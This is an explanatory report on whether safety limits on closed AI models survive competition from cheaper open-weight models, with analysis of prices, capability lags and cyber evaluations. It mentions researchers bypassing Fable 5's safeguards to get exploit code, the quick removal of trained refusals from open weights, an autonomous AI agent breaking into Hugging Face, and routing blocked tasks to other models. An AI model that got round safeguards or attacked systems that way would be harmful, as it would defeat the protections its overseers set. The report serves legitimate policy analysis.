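# Can AI developers keep safety limits on their products when cheaper open-weight models compete?

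## What is a safety-related limit, and how could a cheaper model undermine it?

A safety-related limit is any restriction that an AI developer puts on a product to prevent harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that sell some of the most capable AI models, use several kinds. Their models decline some requests, separate filters block others, and the companies reserve a few abilities for customers who have verified their identity. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run, and users can remove their restrictions. These models trail the best American ones by months and often cost much less. Critics argue that this competition will make safety limits expensive for developers and useless to everyone else. Most of the direct evidence on that claim comes from cybersecurity in 2026.

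### Closed models, open-weight models and hosts

A language model takes in text and predicts what text should follow. Training stores what the model learns in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of sharing a model by how much of it the developer hands over. A developer can keep the model to itself, offer it through an app, or let customers' own software send it requests through an API (application programming interface). In each case the developer keeps the weights. A closed model is one that people can use only through services its developer controls, such as Anthropic's Claude. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu AI's GLM or Moonshot AI's Kimi. People often call these models "open source", but the term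 is imprecise because their developers rarely publish the training code and data as well.

Running a large model takes specialised chips and trained staff, so many customers of open-weight models buy access from a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers. The developer can also be a host. Alibaba, for example, gives away the Qwen weights and charges for running them (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). Because any number of hosts can offer the same weights, the price stays near the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. A closed model has only one seller, who sets its price. Developers and hosts measure and price use by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

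A near-frontier model is slightly less capable than the best models available at the time. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it.

### Four kinds of limit

The mildest limit is a usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of a model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a restaurant owner may not use Claude to write fake reviews of the restaurant. The contract does not itself prevent Claude from writing them, so Anthropic has to notice the violation before it can warn the customer or slow down or close the account.

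A trained refusal is built into the model itself. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so it will usually refuse to write an email that imitates a bank to collect passwords. Open-weight models have trained refusals too, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that this takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples.

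A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. On some Claude models, Anthropic runs classifiers over every request and everything the model reads along the way, including files and search results, so a web page the user never saw can trigger one. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. These errors are called false positives, and some are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means setting the classifier to block requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a very wide margin. If someone asked what a blood test result meant, the system could pass the question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that August. In the company's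 tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the less capable model.

Verified access loosens limits for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. An engineer who tests an employer's servers for weaknesses, for example, needs the kind of help that a classifier would block. OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme offers such people tiers of access to cyber capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else. Its account requirements include identity checks and hardware security keys. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI checks a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the user's device, before deciding how much cyber capability the account gets.

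All of these limits except the trained refusal depend on somebody running the model as a service. A host can write its own usage policy and run its own classifiers, but a customer who dislikes them can pick another host or download the weights.

### The competitive argument

The argument is that users blocked by a limit will switch to a substitute without it. The developer then loses their business without making harm any less likely, because anyone who wanted to cause it has switched too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a short version of this argument in July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, since the limits only make American firms less competitive.

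How good a substitute has to be depends on the blocked task. An open-weight model can be well behind overall and still do the one thing the customer needs. For example, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Anthropic tightened the classifier anyway, which caused more false positives in routine coding. The limit therefore covered work that other available models could already do. Anthropic also claimed that its newest model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, and there was no substitute yet for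 that ability. A wide safety margin therefore blocks a good deal of work that rival models can do, along with the rarer work that they can't.

A blocked user also won't necessarily switch to another model. Taboga argues that customers buy a service that includes the model, the software that runs it through long tasks, connections to their own data, reliable computing capacity and a company they can hold to a contract. Customers who leave have to rebuild integrations and permissions and rewrite tests tuned to one model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues add that staff learn where a particular model is strong and how it fails, and part of that knowledge is useless with another model.

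The argument also applies only to limits that take something away from the customer, and much safety work benefits the customer instead. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers, so it will pay for a safer model. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit, though the provider may spend too little because it receives only part of the gain. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover the limits discussed here, such as classifiers that block help with cyberattacks or pathogens. Customers bear the false positives from these classifiers, while the benefit goes to other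 people.

### Two meanings of "survive"

People tend to conflate two claims in the competitive argument. The commercial claim is that the developer can't afford the limit and will drop it. The claim about protection is that the limit no longer prevents harm, whether or not the developer keeps it. Either can be true without the other. A developer might keep a classifier for years at trivial cost while everyone it was meant to stop uses a different model. Or it might drop an effective classifier because the false positives annoyed too many paying customers.

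Sacks's remark contains both claims, but others make only one. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes Shrenik Kothari, a stock analyst who thinks the cybersecurity limits on American models are creating an opening for competitors but advises against simply removing them. Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who thinks that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

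The usual measure of protection is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. If a free model does a dangerous task equally well, a closed model that also does it adds little risk, so blocking the task in the closed model prevents little harm. But Bengio and colleagues warn that each open-weight release can look harmless next to the models already out, while a series of them can add up to a large increase in risk.

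Gomes goes further and argues that restriction without a supervised alternative can make matters worse, because use moves to places where nobody can audit it. This is plausible, since a developer that loses a user can no longer see what that user does. But Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. It includes the smuggling of export-controlled chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. Neither shows what people do when a model refuses a request.

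### Three groups of users

Most disagreements about the limits become easier to follow once it is clear whose behaviour is in question.

Some customers never encounter the limit because they use models for tasks such as summarising documents or analysing sales figures. They choose a model on price, quality and trust. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the American delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with a US provider and give routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models because they are far cheaper. A developer that loses such work to a cheaper model wouldn't win it back by removing a cybersecurity classifier, so the loss shouldn't be attributed to safety limits.

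Safety limits also block some legitimate users by mistake. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They moved only this job to the open-weight model, and the company said it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models.

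The last group is people who intend harm, the only ones the developer means to stop. Few of the things that keep a business with its supplier apply to them, because they need only one ability, have no integrations to rebuild, and don't care whether the seller will sign a contract. A lack of skill or equipment can hold them back, as can the absence of any open-weight model that can do what they want. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will never bother to remove a model's safeguards, but they worry about the few who are highly motivated.

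A classifier's only input is text, and an attacker's request can look exactly like a defender's. Making the classifier stricter to catch more attackers will usually block more legitimate users too.

### When does a customer leave?

For a business the decision comes down to a sum. Let *A* be the open-weight model's net advantage per month: the value of the work it does minus its price, less the same figure for the closed model, counting every task as if nothing were blocked. Let *B* be the number of tasks the limit blocks in a month, *L* the loss on each, and *S* the cost of switching, spread over the months. The customer leaves when

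*A* + *B* × *L* > *S*

A customer gains by switching when the open model's advantage plus the losses from blocked tasks (*B*) exceeds the monthly cost of switching. For customers whose tasks the limit never blocks, *B* is zero, so the limit doesn't affect whether they gain by switching.

In a hypothetical example, a customer runs 1,000 tasks a month. On a closed model, each task is worth $2.00 to the customer and costs $0.40, for a net value of $1.60. An open-weight model does slightly worse work, worth $1.85 per task, but costs only $0.10, for a net value of $1.75. The open-weight model is therefore better by 15 cents per task, or $150 a month. But switching costs $250 a month, so the customer stays with the closed model.

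Now suppose a classifier blocks 20 of the tasks, and each block costs the customer $10 because a stalled task holds up other work. Adding this $200 loss to the $150 gives $350, which is more than $250, so the customer is better off leaving. Eleven blocked tasks, about one in ninety, would have been enough.

The customer could also use routing, which means sending different tasks to different models. Suppose it costs $50 a month to set up a system that sends only those 20 tasks to the open model. The table assumes that the developer doesn't charge for tasks it blocks.

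| Situation | Customer's net gain per month | Developer's revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked, customer stays | $1,600 | $400 |
| Nothing blocked, customer leaves | $1,500 | $0 |
| 20 tasks blocked, customer stays | $1,400 | $392 |
| 20 tasks blocked, customer leaves | $1,500 | $0 |
| 20 tasks blocked, customer routes them | $1,553 | $392 |

Routing beats leaving by $53, and it costs the developer $8 of revenue where a departure would have cost $400.

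The result would reverse if the open model were 22 cents a task better instead of 15. The customer would still stay if nothing were blocked. With the 20 blocks, though, leaving would beat staying by $170, while routing would beat staying by only about $154, so the developer would lose the whole account because it blocked 2% of the work. Above 25 cents, the customer leaves even if the developer blocks nothing. The competitive argument therefore applies fully only from about 20 to 25 cents, where the open model is nearly attractive enough to win the customer even without the limit.

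Some of the tools for routing requests between models already exist. According to Anthropic's developer guide, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the customer's software receives a refusal with a label such as "cyber" and can have the request retried automatically on an older Claude model. Anthropic keeps the revenue, and the customer loses less if the older model can do the job. The customer's software could use the same label to decide when to try another company's model. Tech Policy Press has published advice that businesses keep an open model ready for production even while they rely mainly on a closed one. A business that follows this advice has already done most of the work needed for routing, and some of the work needed to leave the closed model's developer.

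When customers can easily send individual tasks to different models, a safety limit loses the developer little business but also provides little protection. A customer who can send 20 blocked tasks out of 1,000 to another model has no reason to move the other 980, so the developer can keep the limit. A person who intends harm can switch models just as easily, usually without a business's setup costs, so the limit protects against them only when open-weight models can't yet do the task. Until those models can, defenders with verified access may have a head start, because they can use an ability that attackers can't yet freely obtain.

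## How much cheaper are open-weight models?

An open-weight model can cost a small fraction of what a leading closed model costs, or several times as much as a cheap closed one. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, said that using cheaper models for routine tasks can cut costs by a factor of up to 50. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost about 50 times as much as a small open-weight model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But Meta sells a closed model for even less than DeepSeek's, so much of the saving comes from choosing a smaller model, whether or not its weights are open.

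### Cost per completed task

Developers publish one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers usually also publish a third price, for cached input. A model working as an agent, for example to fix a program, rereads the same files at each of many steps. The developer can save the results of processing those files the first time and charge less for later readings.

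The cached price can matter more than the other two. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million during a suite of tests called the Intelligence Index. The writing cost $11,000. The reading would have cost about $226,000 at the normal input price of $8 per million tokens, but less than $6,000 at the cached price of 20 cents listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

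Models also differ in how many tokens they use. GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 output tokens per task, while its predecessor GLM-5.1 wrote 26,000 at much the same list price (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, makes an even bigger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort when Artificial Analysis (2026) measured it in October.

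Failed attempts cost money too. Let *T* be the cost of the tokens in one attempt, *V* the cost of checking the result, and *s* the share of attempts that succeed. If the customer keeps trying until the model succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance, the average cost per completed task is

(*T* + *V*) / *s*

Suppose one model costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs 15 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. A completed task then costs 20 cents with the first model and about 17 cents with the second. If an employee also spends 50 cents' worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per completed task rises to $1.20 with the first and about $0.72 with the second. If a model can't do a task at all, more attempts won't help, however cheap they are.

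Published comparisons usually don't report the cost per solved task. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* reports a weighted average cost over all the tasks in its index, including those a model failed. This makes models that often fail look cheaper than they are.

### Six models in summer 2026

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with five models available at the time. The last column gives the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index.

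| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Speed, tokens per second | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
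| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |

Output tokens from Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost half as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the test suite with Kimi K3 cost only 29% less. Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six models, which adds to labor costs if an employee is waiting for its answers. Taboga concludes that Kimi K3 was close to frontier models in both capability and price.

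AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI cut the price of Sol to $4 for input and $20 for output. If Sol used the same number of tokens and OpenAI discounted cached input by the same percentage as other input, the test suite would then have cost between $2,300 and $2,750, about the same as on Kimi K3.

Running the suite on GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as on GPT-5.6 Sol and an eighth as much as on Fable 5. But Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost 10% less to run than GLM-5.2, even though xAI charged about 40% more per token.

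The price gap between open and closed models was much wider in January 2025. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, its closest closed rival on reasoning, cost $15 and $60, or 27 times as much. Customers who didn't need a reasoning model could use OpenAI's GPT-4o for $2.50 and $10, about four and a half times R1's price. Later that year, tokens from closed models on one marketplace still cost about six times as much on average as tokens from open ones.

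### Prices in autumn 2026

By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had lowered the prices of their top models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than Fable 5.1. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, also after a 20% cut, and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output.

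Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, did not change its price. It charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, according to Techmeme's *Z.ai prices GLM-5.3 API access*. DeepSeek charged much less. ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* recorded $0.435 and $0.87 for V4 Pro in late August. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported $0.15 and $0.60 for the newer V4.1 Flash, and double those rates at peak hours.

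Some closed models now have low list prices too. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Meta's closed Muse Ember, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna all cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The table combines list prices with Artificial Analysis' October and November measurements of cost per task, mostly at maximum effort.

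| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.41 |
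| Muse Ember | Closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 |

A task on Fable 5.2 cost 44 times as much as on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is close to Krikorian's figure. A task on GPT-6.1 Sol cost only about twice as much as on DeepSeek's model, and Sol succeeded more often. If we treat the index scores as rough success rates, a completed task would cost about $2.31 on Sol and $1.82 on DeepSeek's model. The average task on Muse Ember cost less than a quarter as much as on either open-weight model, and Muse Ember scored slightly higher than both.

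Token prices explain only part of why Muse Ember costs less per task than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Even at peak hours, DeepSeek charges at most three times Muse Ember's price for any type of token, yet a task cost over four times as much with DeepSeek's model. That model must therefore have used more tokens, or a smaller share of cached ones. Larger models had shown a similar pattern in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) put GLM-5.3 at $0.68 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol, with almost the same score, at $0.63, although Sol's output tokens cost more than four times as much.

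Meta built Muse Ember for "the work agents repeat all day", such as extracting data and reading long documents (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). DoorDash plans to give similar work, routine analytics, to Chinese open-weight models. A closed developer can compete on price for such work without loosening any safety limit.

### What sets the price of an open-weight model?

Companies that host an open-weight model compete to sell the same weights, and none of them has to recover the cost of training. In October 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers. The lowest prices per million tokens were just under 2 cents for input and 18 cents for output, compared with the 15 and 60 cents that DeepSeek itself charged off-peak. Prices for closed models vary much less between providers. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing &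 Speed* (2026) shows OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charging $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or 10% more for processing in a particular region.

How low a host can set its prices depends on how many tokens it processes in each hour of chip rental. If a chip rents for $4 an hour and handles 10 million tokens in that time, each million tokens costs the host 40 cents. If better software doubles the output, the cost falls to 20 cents and the host can undercut its rivals. Alderson, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that the most efficient host wins the competition on price regardless of who trained the model. Model design also affects the cost. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion of them for each token, according to Doubleword, a company that hosts the model.

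Short-term price changes don't always reflect changes in the cost of running a model. Overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The input price of V4.1 Flash fell by 80% on 24 November and returned to its old level two days later. The cost of running the model can't have changed that fast. A customer who signs up at a promotional price may soon pay several times more.

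### What self-hosting adds

Companies that run the weights themselves pay for their chips even when nobody is using the model. Taboga points out that they also need staff, a system for testing the model, and continuous monitoring. The work before launch includes choosing a model and a place to run it, testing it thoroughly, perhaps training it further, and checking the files for malware (Kulp 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*).

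Suppose a company is choosing between renting an eight-chip server to run GLM-5.3-Flash and paying Doubleword to host it. Alderson cites the investor Gavin Baker's figures for chip rental, which are about $2 per chip-hour under old contracts and the $4 that owners hope to charge when those contracts expire. Doubleword's real-time price is $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so a request that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs a fifth of a cent. The table shows how many such requests the company would need before renting the chips became cheaper.

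| | $2 per chip-hour | $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for eight chips over 30 days | $11,520 | $23,040 |
| Hosted requests for the same money | 5.8 million | 11.5 million |
| Requests per second to break even, running day and night | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Requests per second to break even, running 40 hours a week | 9.3 | 18.7 |

The last row shows the cost of idle chips. A company whose staff use the model only during office hours needs more than four times as many requests per second to break even, and the eight chips must be able to handle that rate. Every $10,000 a month in staff time adds 5 million requests to the break-even number. If the work can wait a day, Doubleword charges about half its real-time price, which nearly doubles the break-even number.

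Zhipu charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for the larger GLM-5.2, so the same request costs 1.84 cents and the chip rent would cover only 0.6 to 1.3 million requests. That makes self-hosting more competitive, but GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, more than twice as many as GLM-5.3-Flash, so the same chips handle fewer requests. Most companies with modest or uneven demand will probably save more by using a host. Those that self-host often want control over their data, as Hugging Face did when its staff analysed the attack on its systems.

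These costs are less of a barrier to someone who needs a model only briefly. Renting eight chips for four hours at the same rates would cost $64 to $128, though short rentals can cost more per hour than long contracts.

### How much of the closed price pays for safeguards?

A classifier has to process the text it checks, which adds to the developer's computing bill. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of new input and $0.01 per million tokens of cached input for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. If a classifier cost as much to run as Luna, checking everything Fable 5.2 reads would cost about 1% of Fable's price for new input and 5% of its price for cached input. Checking what Fable writes would cost an even smaller share of its output price. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's classifiers may need more or less computing than Luna, and Luna's price includes any profit OpenAI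 makes on it.

Anthropic's prices suggest that customers don't pay separately for safety classifiers. The company released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, a closely related model for selected partners. *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only, yet Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for both models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the November versions also share a price. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic could be spreading the cost of the classifiers over both models, and vetting Mythos customers also costs money.

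When OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20% in November, it also tightened the cybersecurity safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Any cost added by the tighter safeguards was evidently too small to prevent the price cut.

Other causes explain the price gap better. A closed developer has to pay for training and research, and no other company can host its models for less. A shortage of computing power also keeps prices up. Alderson argues that OpenAI could cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% because it had chips to spare, while Anthropic was so short of them that it rented capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2 are 80 times those for Haiku 5.5, a much larger gap than classifiers could plausibly create.

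Safeguards also burden customers in ways the price doesn't reflect. They produce false positives, and Anthropic by default keeps customers' inputs to Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which may rule the models out for a company with strict confidentiality rules. Removing the safeguards would spare customers these burdens but do little about the price. Even if safeguards accounted for half of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, the model would still cost $4 and $20 without them, about three to four and a half times as much as GLM-5.3.

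## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed models?

In 2026 the best open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models could do three to ten months earlier. The range is wide because researchers test different abilities and use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. To judge whether a safety limit still prevents anything, a developer needs to know the lag for the ability that the limit blocks. Cybersecurity is the only dangerous field for which researchers have published estimates of this lag.

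### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's capability lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close in August 2025, with 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind at release.

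The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Without one, Kimi K2.6 would have been 191 days behind by 28 May. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a typical figure of four months, the average of the lags on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Edwards and Emberson use a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one. Because index scores are uncertain, they redrew the test results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. They counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the draws. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

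A small change in the rule can greatly change a single model's lag. GPT-5.2 came out in December and scored 153.7, about two points more than Kimi K2.6. If the draws couldn't separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 but could separate it from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, Kimi K2.6 would count as level with the best closed model of 4 February. Its lag would then be 75 days instead of 153.

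### General ability

The average gap from January to May 2026 was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points for the period since January 2023. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes almost seven months, closer to the six-month lag under the stricter rule than to the headline figure of four months.

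Closed models then improved faster. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. At that rate, closed models gain 8 points in less than four months. Open-weight models can therefore trail by fewer months even if the gap in ability stays the same. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

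Another group of researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, without combining the scores into an index. They set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such crossings, the researchers estimated a current lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private tests.

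R1 and o1-preview look further apart when compared on an average of several tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used such an average and found that R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

Researchers also disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up faster. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, and its rivals then work out what it did. They found that each cycle took about half as long as the one before. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The analysis of 17 benchmarks instead found that the gap had been growing since R1. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point, since R1 came unusually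 close to the best closed models. The halving trend also rests on only three cycles, so it is weak evidence about the next one.

### Why private tests show a larger gap

Public test questions are on the internet, often with their answers. A developer may train on them by accident, because much training data comes from the web, or may deliberately build practice tasks that resemble them. Either raises a model's score by more than it improves the model's work on unfamiliar problems. This makes the gap larger on private tests only if developers of open-weight models do it more than closed developers. The researchers who compared the 17 benchmarks suspect that they do, because the big closed developers have more varied data, get more feedback from paying businesses, and depend less on test scores for attention.

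The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran both kinds of test on GLM-5.2. The table gives percentage scores from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
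| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, although Zhipu had claimed its coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Training on public questions may partly explain why the gap is wider on the private test. Difficulty also explains some of it, since GLM-5.2 is far behind on ExploitBench too, which is public but hard. Every model scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for differences.

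The private tests may also exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of these tests, which may have helped closed models. Some testers also run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that sets a model up badly lowers its score. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It judged the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

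### Cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it.

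In the long test, the model starts inside a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers and tries to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Still, the combined range of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the lag of 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, costing $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time.

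CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. Some commentators had made stronger claims in June. SecureWorld claimed in the headline of its *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that it was too late for restrictions. But finding a flaw is a different skill from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit, Mythos Preview scored more than 2.5 times as high as GLM-5.2.

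The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the benchmark's most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it in about half of the 41 tasks. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes called the results preliminary and did not express the gap in months.

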